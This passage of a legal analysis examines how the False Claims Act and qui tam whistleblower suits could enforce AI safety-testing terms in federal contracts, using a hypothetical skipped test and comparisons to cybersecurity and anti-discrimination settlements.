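An agency may care about a broken safety term and still pay, though, because its staff depend on the model every day and it has no replacement ready. Crowell & Moring's *Second Circuit Reinforces the Relator's Burden to Plead Materiality* reports that a relator may offer other explanations for the agency's behavior, but must support them with plausible facts in the complaint and with evidence later. Arnold & Porter notes that courts have also had to decide whose knowledge counts. An agency's AI specialist may know about a skipped test while the official who approves the invoices does not.

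Four decisions show how courts separate serious breaches from minor ones. The marksmanship case and a later case about inspection records, which the National Law Review describes, both involved Triple Canopy. The D.C. Circuit's *United States, et al v. Halliburton Company, et al* (2017) concerned a contractor's records of how many troops used its recreation centers in Iraq. Benedetto and colleagues describe the fourth case, which concerned a medical practice. The AI examples in the table are invented parallels to these cases.

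| The alleged problem | Could it be material? | A comparable AI breach |
|---|---|---|
| Guards in a combat zone had not met the marksmanship standard | Yes | A cyberdefense model goes into use without the required test of whether it attacks outside systems |
| The security company's inspection records had irregularities | No | The developer ran the safety test but kept poor records of it |
| The contractor inflated its count of recreation center visitors | No | The developer exaggerated how many employees attended safety training |
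| The medical practice's corporate registration had lapsed | No | The developer's membership in an industry safety group had lapsed |

In the marksmanship case, the Fourth Circuit relied partly on common sense, since an agency paying for armed guards would want to know that they could not shoot straight. In the recreation center case, the visitor count was unrelated to the costs the contractor billed. A relator suing over a broken safety term must therefore explain what the test was for and why this buyer wanted it.

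### What the company believed

The Supreme Court explained scienter in a case against SuperValu and Safeway, two chains with retail pharmacies. Government health programs often limited their payment for a drug to the pharmacy's "usual and customary" price. Both chains had cut prices to compete with Walmart, which sold many drugs at $4 for a 30-day supply, but kept reporting their higher retail prices. The relators had evidence that Safeway charged $10 in 94 percent of its cash sales of a 90-day supply of one cholesterol drug, while reporting prices as high as $108. SuperValu executives had called their discount program a "stealthy approach" in emails.

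The Seventh Circuit ruled for the companies anyway, reasoning that their own beliefs did not matter because a reasonable person could have understood "usual and customary" to mean the retail price. The Supreme Court unanimously set that ruling aside in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc.* (2023). It held that scienter depends on what the defendant knew and believed when it submitted the claim, so an interpretation that its lawyers think of years later is no defense.

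The opinion illustrates this with a road sign that reads "Drive Only Reasonable Speeds". A driver who knows nothing else may have no idea what the limit is. But if a police officer told him that morning that anything over 50 miles per hour is unreasonable, and the cars around him are all going 48, he can hardly drive 80 and then claim the sign was unclear.

Many safety terms are vague, such as a requirement for "appropriate safeguards" against misuse. After *SuperValu*, a developer cannot escape liability merely because another company might have considered its safeguards appropriate. The agency may have told the developer in writing that it expected a filter for questions about pathogens, or the developer's own safety team may have warned that the model was unfit for release without one. If managers knew this and billed anyway without a filter, they may have known that the bill was misleading.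 Even a voluntary safety framework on the company's website could be useful evidence, because it shows what the company thought appropriate.

A vague term still makes the case harder to win. The Court assumed that the reported prices were wrong, so its ruling doesn't help a relator prove falsity. The relator would have to persuade a judge or jury that the safeguards were inappropriate, and experts may disagree about that. A company whose managers sincerely thought weak safeguards were enough has not knowingly made a false claim, even if their judgment was poor.

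Because the test focuses on what a company believed, a careful safety team that writes down its doubts creates evidence against its employer, while a company that never considers the risk leaves little evidence. The Act's "deliberate ignorance" standard covers managers who suspect a problem and avoid checking. The Court did not decide whether the Act also covers a company that should have noticed an obvious risk but didn't.

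Courts also disagree about whether the company must know that the requirement was material. In implied certification cases, many courts require the relator to prove this as well as knowledge of the breach. The Fifth Circuit ruled in 2025 that a relator did not have to prove that knowledge of materiality where the company had made express false statements. A false signed certificate of testing therefore helps a relator because it is an express false statement and may make knowledge simpler to prove.

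### The skipped test, element by element

In the hypothetical case of the skipped test, the first element is easily met because the developer sent its invoices to a federal agency. Only the invoices for the period after the untested upgrade can be challenged under an implied certification theory, since the developer had complied until then.

Whether the invoices are false depends partly on their wording. If they name the upgraded model, and the contract says that the developer will supply only tested versions, the relator can argue that each invoice was a half-truth. If they give only a price and a month, the suit has a better chance in the Fourth Circuit than in the Ninth. Fraudulent inducement applies only if the developer already planned to skip tests when it signed. The contract has no refund provision that would support a reverse false claim.

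To prove scienter, the relator needs evidence connecting the skipped test to the bills. An email telling the manager who approves invoices that the test was skipped would probably be enough, if the manager also knew the contract required it. If only the research team knew, the company will argue that the people who billed the agency acted honestly. The relator could answer that senior managers suspected the test had been skipped and avoided asking, or that the research director knew and let the billing continue.

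Materiality is the most uncertain element. The developer would argue that the agency bought a chatbot, that the chatbot worked, and that the test mainly protected the public from other users. The relator would reply that the agency named a specific test and required it before every upgrade, which it had no reason to do if it didn't care about the result. The relator could probably survive an early motion to dismiss. Winning at trial would be much easier with testimony that the agency would have refused the upgrade, or proof that it had rejected untested upgrades from other vendors. Few agencies will have a record of such rejections while AI safety terms are new. Benedetto and colleagues note that a relator can begin a suit without one, because past enforcement is only one factor in materiality.

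### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose first that the contracting officer learned about the skipped test before the next invoice and still paid in full for the rest of the contract. The case would probably fail on materiality. If the developer itself had told the officer, the relator would also struggle to show that it had misled anyone. The relator's best hope would be to explain why the agency kept paying, for example because it needed to keep a public service running while it pressed the developer to run the test.

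Reporting to the contracting officer is among the safest options for an employee under section 4712, but it also gives the agency knowledge that may undermine a later qui tam suit. Invoices paid before the report can still be challenged, but if the agency keeps paying afterward, the developer will argue that the agency would have paid the earlier ones even if it had known. An unproven allegation is weaker evidence of what the agency knew than a confirmed finding, so the relator can argue that officials were still investigating when they paid.

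Suppose instead that the agency knew nothing, but the contract required only "appropriate testing" before an upgrade. The developer ran a short general test but skipped the dangerous-capability test. The relator would have trouble proving that the contract required anything more, so the case could fail on falsity. Even if the short test was inadequate, the developer could win on scienter by showing that its managers thought it was enough. An internal message calling the short test "something to show the agency" would make that defense much less believable.

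Finally, suppose the contract named the test but the engineer responsible made an honest mistake. She thought the upgrade was a minor repair that did not need testing, and the managers who approved the invoices had no reason to doubt her. The developer has still broken the contract, and the agency can demand the test. But nobody knew or suspected that the bills were misleading, or ignored a serious risk that they were, so the suit fails for lack of scienter.

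That defense ends once the developer learns of the mistake. If a colleague points out the error in March and the developer bills again in April without telling the agency, the April invoice can be a knowing false claim. Under Section 3729, keeping an overpayment also creates an obligation to the government, so if the missing test meant that the agency had paid too much before March, concealing that could be a reverse false claim.

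## How a qui tam suit runs and what it pays

Title 31, Section 3730 of the U.S. Code sets out how a qui tam suit proceeds. The government keeps most of any recovery, so the Justice Department can study the case before the developer learns of it and retains considerable control afterward.

### Filing under seal

The relator files the complaint in federal court under seal, so neither the public nor the developer can see it. The relator also gives the government a copy and a written account of substantially all the important evidence they have. In the invented case, that evidence would include the clause requiring the test, proof that nobody ran it, and the invoices that followed.

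The seal lasts at least 60 days while the Justice Department investigates. The department can ask the court for extensions if it has good cause, and section 3730 sets no limit on how many. An employee who still works for the developer may therefore have to keep the suit secret from colleagues for a long time. The employee can drop the case only if the court and the Attorney General both consent in writing.

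### Join, decline or dismiss

After investigating, the department either intervenes, taking over the case, or declines. If it intervenes, the relator remains a party, but the government can settle over the relator's objection if the court finds the terms fair. If it declines, the relator may continue alone at their own expense. A relator who does so and loses may also have to pay the developer's legal fees if the court finds the suit was clearly frivolous or meant to harass.

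Whether the department joins a case is a good predictor of how it will end. According to Mondaq's *Qui Tam Lawsuits Introduce Uncertainty Over Public Authority*, the department joined about 25 percent of cases between January 2009 and June 2020. Roughly 90 percent of those settled, compared with about 10 percent of the cases that relators pursued alone. Some of the difference presumably comes from the department choosing the stronger cases. The department might be more hesitant to join a suit over a skipped AI safety test because such a suit would be unfamiliar.

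The government can also end a suit, even one it earlier declined to join. The Fifth Circuit upheld such a dismissal on November 13, 2026, in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*, an opinion by Judge Don Willett. Brook Jackson had worked for Ventavia, which ran three of the sites in Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial. She alleged that fabricated data and other misconduct in the trial had helped Pfizer win authorization for a vaccine that the government then bought. The government declined to join her suit but later intervened to dismiss it, arguing that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public health policy and would burden federal agencies with requests for evidence.

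Jackson's case resembles a possible AI suit because it concerned safety testing of a product the government wanted people to use. An administration that wants agencies to adopt AI quickly could make similar arguments against a suit over a skipped test. The relator is entitled to notice and an opportunity for a hearing, but the court still dismissed Jackson's claims.

### The relator's share

A successful relator receives 15 to 25 percent of the recovery if the government intervened and 25 to 30 percent if it did not. The developer must also pay the relator's reasonable expenses and legal fees. If the government pursues the money another way, such as through an administrative penalty proceeding, the relator keeps the same rights in that proceeding.

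Some relators get a smaller share. In a case the government joins, a relator whose suit rests mainly on information others have already made public gets at most 10 percent. A court may also reduce the share of someone who "planned and initiated" the violation, and a relator convicted of a crime for their part in it gets nothing. The reduction for planning and initiating could apply to a manager who ordered an engineer to skip a test, but probably not to the engineer.

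### The first-to-file rule

Once a relator has sued, nobody except the government may bring a related suit based on the same facts. The Justice Department's *FCA Primer* (2011) calls this the first-to-file bar. If two researchers separately discover the skipped test and one files on Monday, the other cannot sue over it on Tuesday, even with better evidence. A relator also cannot sue over conduct for which the government is already seeking money in a civil suit or penalty proceeding.

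These rules encourage employees to file quickly. But a hasty complaint may lack evidence the case will later need about what managers knew or whether the agency cared about the test.

### The public disclosure bar

A court must generally dismiss a qui tam suit if substantially the same allegations or transactions were already public through one of three channels:

- a federal hearing in which the government or its agent was a party
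- a federal report, hearing, audit or investigation, including one by Congress or the Government Accountability Office
- the news media

The government can prevent dismissal under the public disclosure bar by opposing it. A relator can also avoid the bar by qualifying as an "original source". To qualify, the relator must either have voluntarily given the government the information before it became public, or have independent knowledge that materially adds to what is public and give it to the government before suing.

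A developer's published safety framework should rarely trigger the public disclosure bar, because a reader can't tell from the promises in it whether the company broke them or whether an agency wrote them into a contract.

A system card, which a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and known risks, is a harder case. If the card leaves out a test that the contract requires, a careful outsider might compare the two and infer a breach. The bar would then apply only if the card came from "the news media", a term section 3730 does not define. The developer could argue that a public website informs people as a newspaper does. The relator could reply that a company describing its own product is not a news organization. The term's ordinary meaning favors the relator, but a judge who wants to discourage suits built from public documents might read it more broadly.

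A federal agency's published evaluation of the model would clearly fall within the second channel. A safety report that the developer files with California would not, because that channel covers only federal reports. But a newspaper article about the filing could fall within the third channel.

Whether press coverage triggers the public disclosure bar depends on how much of the story it reveals. If a newspaper reports that a developer released a model without a promised test but does not mention a federal contract, the relator can argue that the public learned about a broken promise but not about a false bill. If the article also describes the contract and the payments, the bar probably applies even if the reporter never used the word "fraud", because section 3730 refers to "allegations or transactions".

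The developer's own employees have an advantage here. An internal email showing that the manager who approved the invoices knew about the skipped test would add a great deal to what almost any article had reported. An outside researcher who works only from system cards and news stories has no such evidence.

An employee who reports to the contracting officer before any article appears can qualify as an original source in the first way, but one who goes to a journalist first must rely on the second.

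### Retaliation protection under section 3730(h)

The False Claims Act's own protection against retaliation overlaps with section 4712, and an employee may be able to use both.

| | Section 4712 | Section 3730(h) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Employees | Employees, contractors and agents |
| What they must have done | Disclosed evidence of one of five kinds of wrongdoing | Taken lawful steps to further a False Claims Act suit or to stop a violation of the Act |
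| Who must receive the report | Someone on a fixed list | No list |
| Where the case starts | The agency's inspector general | Federal district court |
| Deadline | Three years to complain | Three years to sue |
| Back pay | The pay lost | Twice the pay lost, with interest |

Section 3730(h) is especially useful to outside specialists who test models. But it protects a person's efforts only if they concern false claims, and danger to the public is not enough on its own.

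Willett explains that employees who sue for retaliation must plausibly allege that they engaged in protected activity, that their employer knew about it, and that the employer punished them for it. Jackson worked at Ventavia for about two weeks, repeatedly told supervisors about breaches of the clinical trial's rules, and recommended that the company pause enrollment. She also reported her concerns to the Food and Drug Administration, and Ventavia fired her the same day for not being a "good fit". The trial judge held that she had not adequately alleged protected activity or Ventavia's knowledge of it, and the Fifth Circuit affirmed.

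An employee who reports only that a model is unsafe runs a similar risk, because the company can treat the report as an ordinary complaint about quality. As under section 4712, the employee is safer if the report also mentions the invoices.

### The company's duty to report itself

Since November 2008, contractors have had to tell the government about credible evidence of False Claims Act violations connected with a contract, including their own violations, according to Mondaq's *DC Circuit's Civil False Claims Act Decision Provides Clarity for Government Contractors*.

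If an employee sends the compliance office an email documenting the clause, the missing test result and the invoices, the company can therefore face a difficult decision about whether this is credible evidence. It may honestly conclude that it is not. The duty to disclose covers violations of the Act, so a breach alone does not trigger it, and materiality and scienter are often debatable.

Under the U.S. Code (2010), a court may award as little as double damages instead of triple if the company promptly gives investigators all the information it has about the violation. Telling an agency privately does not make the matter public, so it should not trigger the public disclosure bar. But the government might then sue first, and the employee could no longer bring a qui tam suit over the same conduct.

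### Damages when the product works

The government recovers three times its damages, so the amount depends heavily on how much the missing test was worth. The leading case is *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.*, from the D.C. Circuit (2010). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had hired the company for advice related to recycling radioactive material. The contracts required the company to avoid conflicts of interest and disclose any that arose, but it had business relationships with companies involved in that recycling. A jury put the government's damages at $1,973,839.61. The trial judge tripled that figure and added $577,500 in penalties.

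SAIC argued that the government had lost nothing, since the company had delivered all the work and officials had praised it. The appeals court disagreed, because the commission had paid for advice that was both technically sound and free from potential bias. A jury could therefore find that advice from a company with conflicts of interest was worth less.

But the court also rejected the trial judge's instruction to jurors to ignore the value of what SAIC delivered. It set aside the fraud verdict because the judge had let jurors combine pieces of knowledge held by different employees, and then explained how to calculate damages at any new trial. The usual measure is the value of the service as promised minus its value as delivered. If nobody can determine the value as promised, the jury subtracts the value of what the government received from what it paid. The government recovers the full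 price only if it proves that it received nothing of value.

The two sides in the invented case could reach very different figures under these rules:

- **Nothing.** The developer would say that the chatbot worked equally well with or without the test.
- **The cost of the test.** If running it would have cost $200,000, tripled damages would be $600,000.
- **A tenth of the price.** If an untested model was worth 10 percent less to the agency, the loss would be $5 million and tripled damages $15 million.
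- **The full price.** If an untested model was worthless to the agency, tripled damages would be $150 million.

The last figure is unrealistic if agency staff used the chatbot every day. The D.C. Circuit said SAIC could offer the commission's continued use of its work as evidence of value.

The developer's argument for zero damages has some support. Mondaq's *DC Circuit Confirms Broader Applicability of Net Loss Approach to FCA Damages* describes a later case in which a Medicaid provider had not kept required documents. The court held that the missing documents did not reduce the value of the medical services, so the government had no damages and the relator could share only in the penalties. A developer that ran the safety test but lost the report would be in a similar position. If nobody ran the test, the relator can argue that the agency paid for a lower risk and did not get it. The relator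 might estimate that loss by comparing the prices of tested and untested models, or by finding out what the agency would have paid someone else to run the test.

Grants can lead to larger damages. The D.C. Circuit noted that when a program exists to benefit third parties, the government can more easily show that it received nothing and recover every payment. A developer that took a federal grant for a public safety study and faked the results might owe three times the whole grant.

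### What the invented case would pay

Each false claim also carries a penalty of $14,308 to $28,619 (eCFR, *Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment*). These amounts date from July 2025 and normally rise with inflation every year, but Vought (2026), in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, told agencies to keep using them because a government shutdown had prevented officials from producing the price data needed for the adjustment.

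The table uses the 10 percent estimate and assumes that all 24 invoices were false, which would be true only if the developer had already skipped the test when it sent the first invoice or had lied to win the contract. The right-hand column shows the same calculation for a $1 license covering the whole government.

| | $50 million contract | $1 license |
|---|---|---|
| Government's loss | $5 million | $1 at most |
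| Loss tripled | $15 million | $3 |
| False invoices | 24 | 1 |
| Penalties | $343,392 to $686,856 | $14,308 to $28,619 |
| Total | $15,343,392 to $15,686,856 | $14,311 to $28,622 |
| Relator's share if the government joins | $2.30 million to $3.92 million | $2,147 to $7,156 |
| Relator's share if it declines | $3.84 million to $4.71 million | $3,578 to $8,587 |

If the untested upgrade came late in the contract and affected only six invoices of equal size, every dollar figure for the large contract would be a quarter as large. The relator would then receive between about $575,000 and $1.18 million. That is a large sum, but it may not seem enough to someone who gives up a career and valuable stock in an AI company.

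### Why a $1 license yields so little

A developer may sell its model to the government at a token price, perhaps hoping for larger contracts later. Federal staff may use the model as heavily as one that costs millions, so a skipped test could be just as dangerous. But the possible recovery of $28,622 would barely cover a few days of a lawyer's work. Although the developer would have to pay the relator's reasonable legal fees if the suit succeeded, few lawyers would risk losing for a share of that sum.

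A relator might argue that damages should depend on the value of the service rather than its price, which is the D.C. Circuit's usual measure. If the tested model was worth $50 million to the government and the untested one $45 million, the loss would be $5 million whatever the government paid. The argument is risky because the same court required proof that the false claim caused the government to make payments it would otherwise have withheld, and here the only payment was $1. Under the court's alternative measure, price paid minus value received, the government lost nothing because it received far more than it paid for.

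More invoices would help somewhat. If the developer sent 40 agencies separate invoices for $1 each, the penalties would total between $572,320 and $1,144,760. The developer could then invoke the constitutional ban on excessive fines, since the minimum penalty on a $1 invoice is more than 14,000 times the price. Mondaq's *Qui Tam Quandaries* reports that courts have been reducing penalties far out of proportion to the damages, and that ratios above four to one may be a problem except in egregious cases. The law firm Steptoe reports that in a case against CVS and its subsidiary Omnicare, a court limited the penalties to $542 million, about four times the damages the jury had found.

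### Recent filings and recoveries

According to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*, relators filed 1,297 qui tam suits in the year to September 30, 2025, up from the previous record of 980 a year earlier. Settlements and judgments also reached a record of more than $6.8 billion, of which more than $5.3 billion came from qui tam suits.

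These totals call for some caution. Six cases produced nearly 60 percent of the year's recoveries, according to Covington's *Justice Department Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), and judgments in three of them, worth more than $2.8 billion, are on appeal. Health care cases accounted for more than $5.7 billion of the total, and all other cases, including those involving procurement, loans and customs duties, accounted for about $1.1 billion.

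Steptoe puts relators' awards for the year at over $330 million. That is about 6 percent of the qui tam total, well below the usual 15 percent minimum, probably because the total includes judgments that companies have not yet paid. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* gives the example of a $1.6 billion verdict against Janssen, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary.

Covington also reports that relators won more than $2.2 billion in cases the government declined to join. The Janssen verdict accounts for most of that sum, so the total is weak evidence that relators generally do well without the government.

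### Are qui tam suits constitutional?

Companies increasingly argue that Congress had no power to let private people sue on the government's behalf. The Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* concerned the government's power to dismiss a qui tam suit. Justice Thomas wrote in dissent that there were substantial arguments that these suits are "inconsistent with Article II", the part of the Constitution that gives executive power to the president. Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026) notes that Justices Kavanaugh and Barrett agreed with him on this issue.

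On September 30, 2024, Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle in Florida became the first federal judge to adopt the argument. Clarissa Zafirov, a physician, had accused her employer, Florida Medical Associates, of defrauding Medicare. Mizelle dismissed the suit under the Appointments Clause, which requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint officers of the United States. She reasoned that relators are officers because they hold a continuing position and exercise significant federal power, and that nobody had appointed Zafirov.

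The Eleventh Circuit unanimously reversed her on September 1, 2026. According to the National Law Review's *The Battle Continues*, the court held that a relator's role is not a continuing position because it lasts for only one case. Seyfarth's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) reports that the Fifth, Sixth, Ninth and Tenth Circuits had already rejected similar challenges.

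The Eleventh Circuit left the trial court to decide whether qui tam suits violate the Vesting Clause, which gives the executive power to the president, or the Take Care Clause, which requires the president to see that the laws are faithfully executed. Both questions depend on how much control the president must have over lawsuits in the government's name. The government's power to dismiss a suit like Jackson's is a good argument that the president has enough. But the government has become more cautious in defending qui tam suits. *Qui Tam Quandaries* reports that in an April 2025 brief, the government conceded that there would be "substantial questions" about these suits if they were a new invention, and relied on their long history.

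The Third Circuit is considering the issue in *United States ex rel. Penelow v. Janssen Products*, the appeal from the $1.64 billion verdict. The government had declined to join, so the relators tried the case themselves. Mondaq's *The Third Circuit Joins The FCA Constitutionality Debate* reports that at the argument, two of the three judges asked why Janssen's side had challenged all qui tam suits instead of only those that relators conduct alone. The court later appointed a mediator, and Morrison Foerster described the case as still pending on October 12, 2026.

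A ruling limited to cases the government declines to join would matter a great deal for AI safety terms, because an employee whose legal theory is new may well have to sue without the government's help. Morrison Foerster thinks the issue is probably headed to the Supreme Court, but Barnes & Thornburg's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds FCA's Qui Tam Provisions Against Appointments Clause Challenge* suggests that review is less likely now that the appeals courts agree and part of the Florida case is back before the trial judge.

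If the Court struck down qui tam suits, the Justice Department could still sue developers under the Act, and employees could still bring it evidence. Section 3730(h) would probably still protect them, since it covers "other efforts" to stop violations as well as lawsuits. But employees could no longer sue when the department declined to, and they would lose their right to a share of the money recovered.

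## What happened when cybersecurity and anti-discrimination terms were enforced this way

Cybersecurity is the closest test so far of whether a federal contract can enforce a technical safety duty. A missing security control, like a missing safety test, may not affect how the product works, and the customer may never notice it. Contractors have still paid millions of dollars to settle claims that they billed the government without providing the security their contracts required, often after one of their own employees sued.

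### How defense contracts made security measurable

Federal Acquisition Regulation clause 52.204-21 requires contractors to apply basic safeguards to any system that holds federal contract information. A stricter clause in the Defense Department's supplement to the regulation, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires "adequate security" for systems that hold covered defense information, such as technical drawings of military parts. It also requires contractors to report cyber incidents.

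The "adequate security" clause refers to NIST SP 800-171, a list of security controls published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards laboratory. Mayer Brown's *False Claims Act Enforcement* (2026) dates that reference to 2015. The list includes specific requirements, such as protection against malicious software and a written security plan. Without the list, "adequate security" would be as hard to enforce as "appropriate testing".

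Two other defense clauses require contractors to report their scores against the list, according to the National Law Review. A perfect score is 110. Contractors lose points for each missing control, and several points for each of the most important ones, so a score can fall as low as -203. Contractors have mostly graded themselves, but the department's new Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification program requires some of them to pass outside audits.

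On October 6, 2021, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco announced that the Justice Department would use the False Claims Act against contractors and grantees with poor cybersecurity. The department's announcement, *Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco Announces New Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative*, lists three kinds of knowing misconduct as targets: providing deficient cybersecurity products or services, misrepresenting security practices, and failing to monitor and report incidents. The initiative's main effect was to let companies and potential relators know that the department's fraud lawyers wanted these cases. It created no new duties for contractors.

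### Six suits by insiders

| Contractor and year of settlement | What the contractor allegedly lacked or misrepresented | Who sued | Settlement | Relator's payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne, 2022 | Compliance with defense and NASA cybersecurity clauses | A former employee | $9 million | $2.61 million (29%) |
| Penn State, 2024 | Required controls, and its plans for adding them | A former chief information officer of its research laboratory | $1.25 million | $250,000 (20%) |
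| MORSECORP, 2025 | Required controls, security plans and an accurate score | Its head of security | $4.6 million | $851,000 (19%) |
| Raytheon, 2025 | A security plan and controls for an internal development system | A former director of engineering | $8.4 million | $1.512 million (18%) |
| Illumina, 2025 | Secure software that met published standards | A former director for platform management | $9.8 million | $1.9 million (19%) |
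| Georgia Tech, 2025 | Antivirus tools, a security plan and a valid score | Two former members of its cybersecurity team | $875,000 | $201,250 (23%) |

The MORSECORP case shows most clearly why a score helps. MORSECORP, a software developer, admitted the facts set out in the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. In January 2021 it gave itself a score of 104. In July 2022 an outside consultant told it that the true score was -142. It did not correct the score until June 2023, three months after the government had served it with a subpoena. By then its head of security, Kevin Berich, had already sued (Foley 2025). A gap of 246 points would have been hard to explain as a difference of professional opinion, and the consultant's message showed when the company had learned that its score was wrong.

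Georgia Tech reported a cybersecurity score of 98 for its whole campus. The Department of Justice's *United States Files Suit Against the Georgia Institute of Technology* (2024) alleges that the university had no campus-wide computer system and had scored a "fictitious" one. It also alleges that one laboratory went without antivirus software until December 2021 because its head professor objected to it. The department's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000* alleges that the university had to submit a score to win its contracts, which supports an argument for fraudulent inducement. The university denied the allegations, according to CyberScoop.

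Penn State's scores, by contrast, showed that it lacked some controls. According to the Department of Justice's *The Pennsylvania State University Agrees to Pay $1.25M*, the university misstated when it would add them and did not pursue its plans to do so. An AI developer could make the same mistake by telling an agency that it will finish an overdue safety test by June when nobody has scheduled it.

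Raytheon allegedly used a noncompliant system for work on 29 defense contracts and subcontracts. The Department of Justice's *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group to Pay $8.4M* also named Nightwing as a party to the settlement because Nightwing had acquired the business after the alleged violations. An AI company that buys a smaller developer could also be held responsible for tests the developer skipped years earlier.

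Illumina's case is the closest to one against an AI developer because the alleged defect was in the product it sold. According to the Department of Justice's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, the company sold federal agencies gene-sequencing machines with vulnerable software, gave its product-security staff too little support, and falsely claimed that the software met standards from NIST and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The announcement does not mention a self-assessment score. A relator can therefore bring a case without one if the company has made some other specific claim about its product.

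Five of the six settlements came after the government had investigated or joined. In the sixth, Aerojet's, the former employee Brian Markus litigated the case himself and settled on the second day of trial, according to the Department of Justice's *Aerojet Rocketdyne Agrees to Pay $9 Million*. His 29 percent share was the highest of the six. His suit was already years old when Monaco announced the initiative, so the department's new priorities had little to do with its success.

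These suits were possible partly because most of the relators worked in security or engineering management, where they could see what their companies were doing. They could also compare it with a public standard, whereas an AI safety researcher may never see the contract.

### Cases without a whistleblower

The government sometimes finds these violations without a relator. In October 2021, LOGZONE, a small defense contractor in Alabama, scored its own cybersecurity at 110, the maximum. Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement* reports that government assessors scored it at -170 in February 2024. The company paid $507,144 in June 2026 to settle allegations about its Navy contracts, according to Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor* (2026).

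The Department of Justice's *California Defense Contractor and Private Equity Firm Agree to Pay $1.75M* describes missing controls and how Aero Turbine and its private equity owner, Gallant Capital Partners, gave sensitive files to a software firm in Egypt without authorization. The companies received credit for reporting themselves and cooperating.

Mayer Brown describes a third case that is even closer to a skipped safety test. A military health benefits contractor allegedly failed to run the vulnerability scans its contract required, ignored warnings from auditors and its own staff, and certified that it had complied. It paid $11.2 million in February 2025. The hypothetical AI developer that skipped its dangerous-capability test sent the agency no false certificate, so the case against it would be weaker.

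### Liability without a data breach

Penn State settled although nobody alleged that an outsider had broken into its systems, and Illumina settled although, as the IAPP notes, nobody alleged an actual data breach. The department's announcements about MORSECORP, Raytheon and Georgia Tech allege no breach either. But the complaint against Aerojet described state-sponsored hacking attempts, according to FCW's *Federal contractor to pay $9M to resolve cyber-related false claims case* (2022), and Aero Turbine did expose sensitive files.

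This is encouraging for AI safety terms, which are meant to prevent harm. A relator could sue before anyone used an untested model in an attack. But settlements may be smaller when no harm has occurred. Crowell & Moring (2024) noted that Penn State's agreement, unlike nearly all the earlier ones, did not mention restitution (repayment of the government's loss). The firm suggested that the department may have found it hard to prove actual damages without a breach. Raytheon's $8.4 million settlement, by comparison, included $4.2 million in restitution, according to the Air Force Office of Special Investigations' *Price of Fraud*. The total was twice the restitution, whereas a court could have awarded triple damages.

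None of the six cases produced a judgment that the contractor had violated the False Claims Act. MORSECORP admitted the underlying facts but settled before a court decided whether they amounted to fraud. A company may settle to avoid legal costs, bad publicity or the risk of losing future contracts. The settlements are therefore good evidence that the Justice Department can get money for broken security terms, but weaker evidence that relators would win at trial.

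### The totals, and what officials said in 2026

According to Mayer Brown, the Justice Department recovered more than $52 million from nine cybersecurity settlements in fiscal year 2025. It had reached 15 such settlements since the initiative began, and the annual total had more than tripled in each of the previous two years. But $52 million is less than 1 percent of that year's False Claims Act recoveries.

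The department no longer uses the initiative's name but still follows its approach. In January 2026, Deputy Assistant Attorney General Brenna Jenny said that cyber-fraud cases are "not about data breaches" but are "premised on misrepresentations". She also expected qui tam filings to keep increasing, according to the Data Protection Report. Her distinction limits how much False Claims Act suits can do for safety, because a contractor that openly admits to weak security or a skipped test has made no misrepresentation for the department to pursue.

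### Anti-discrimination terms and the IBM settlement

The Trump administration has also used the False Claims Act to enforce anti-discrimination terms. Executive Order 14173, which President Trump signed in January 2025, directs agencies to include two terms in every contract and grant. One requires the recipient to certify that it operates no diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs that violate federal anti-discrimination law. The other requires it to agree that its compliance with that law is material to the government's payment decisions.

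In May 2025, the Justice Department launched a Civil Rights Fraud Initiative to bring such cases. Its first settlement came on April 10, 2026, when IBM agreed to pay $17,077,043. In *IBM Pays $17 Million to Resolve Allegations of Discrimination*, the department alleged that IBM had tied bonuses to demographic targets, and had altered interview criteria and restricted some training and mentoring programs on the basis of race or sex. IBM received credit for cooperating and for changing or ending some of these practices. It denied liability, according to Morrison Foerster. About $8.2 million of the payment was restitution, according to Insurance Journal's *IBM Agrees to Pay Government $17 Million in DEI Settlement* (2026), so IBM, like Raytheon, paid about twice the restitution amount.

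The department did not allege that IBM's technology or services were defective. The settlement is therefore useful to a relator suing an AI developer that skipped a required test but delivered a working model, because it suggests that the department is willing to seek money for breach of a term that mainly protects people other than the buyer.

It is less obvious how to calculate that price. Mondaq describes two possible approaches in DEI cases. A plaintiff could argue that the agency would never have awarded the contract had it known the truth, or seek to recover the cost of the discriminatory programs that the contractor passed on to the government. A relator suing an AI developer could use the first approach in a case of fraudulent inducement, but the second doesn't fit a skipped test well, because skipping the test saves the developer money.

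The IBM case did not test the new order's language on materiality. Latham & Watkins traces the allegations to Title VII of the Civil Rights Act and to an older equal opportunity clause, which implemented an executive order that Trump has since revoked. Mondaq reports that the defense department and the General Services Administration have removed that clause from their contracts through class deviations, which let an agency formally depart from procurement regulations before any rulemaking. If IBM had fought the case, it could have argued that a clause agencies were deleting could not have been important to them. The government could have replied that Title VII applied with or without the clause.

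### Can a contract declare its own terms material?

A contract clause declaring a term material probably does not bind a court, since under *Escobar* even an express condition of payment is not decisive. The Supreme Court gave the example of a government health contract that requires American-made staplers, where using foreign ones would not automatically be fraud. If such a clause were binding, an agency could make the stapler requirement material by adding one sentence to the contract.

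A contractor's signature on the declaration may not settle whether the term is material. Materiality is an element of the statute, and courts generally do not let parties decide a legal question by agreeing on the answer. Contractors also have little choice about signing a term that appears in every federal contract. The government can reasonably reply that it seems unfair to let a company agree that the term matters, take the money, and later argue the opposite.

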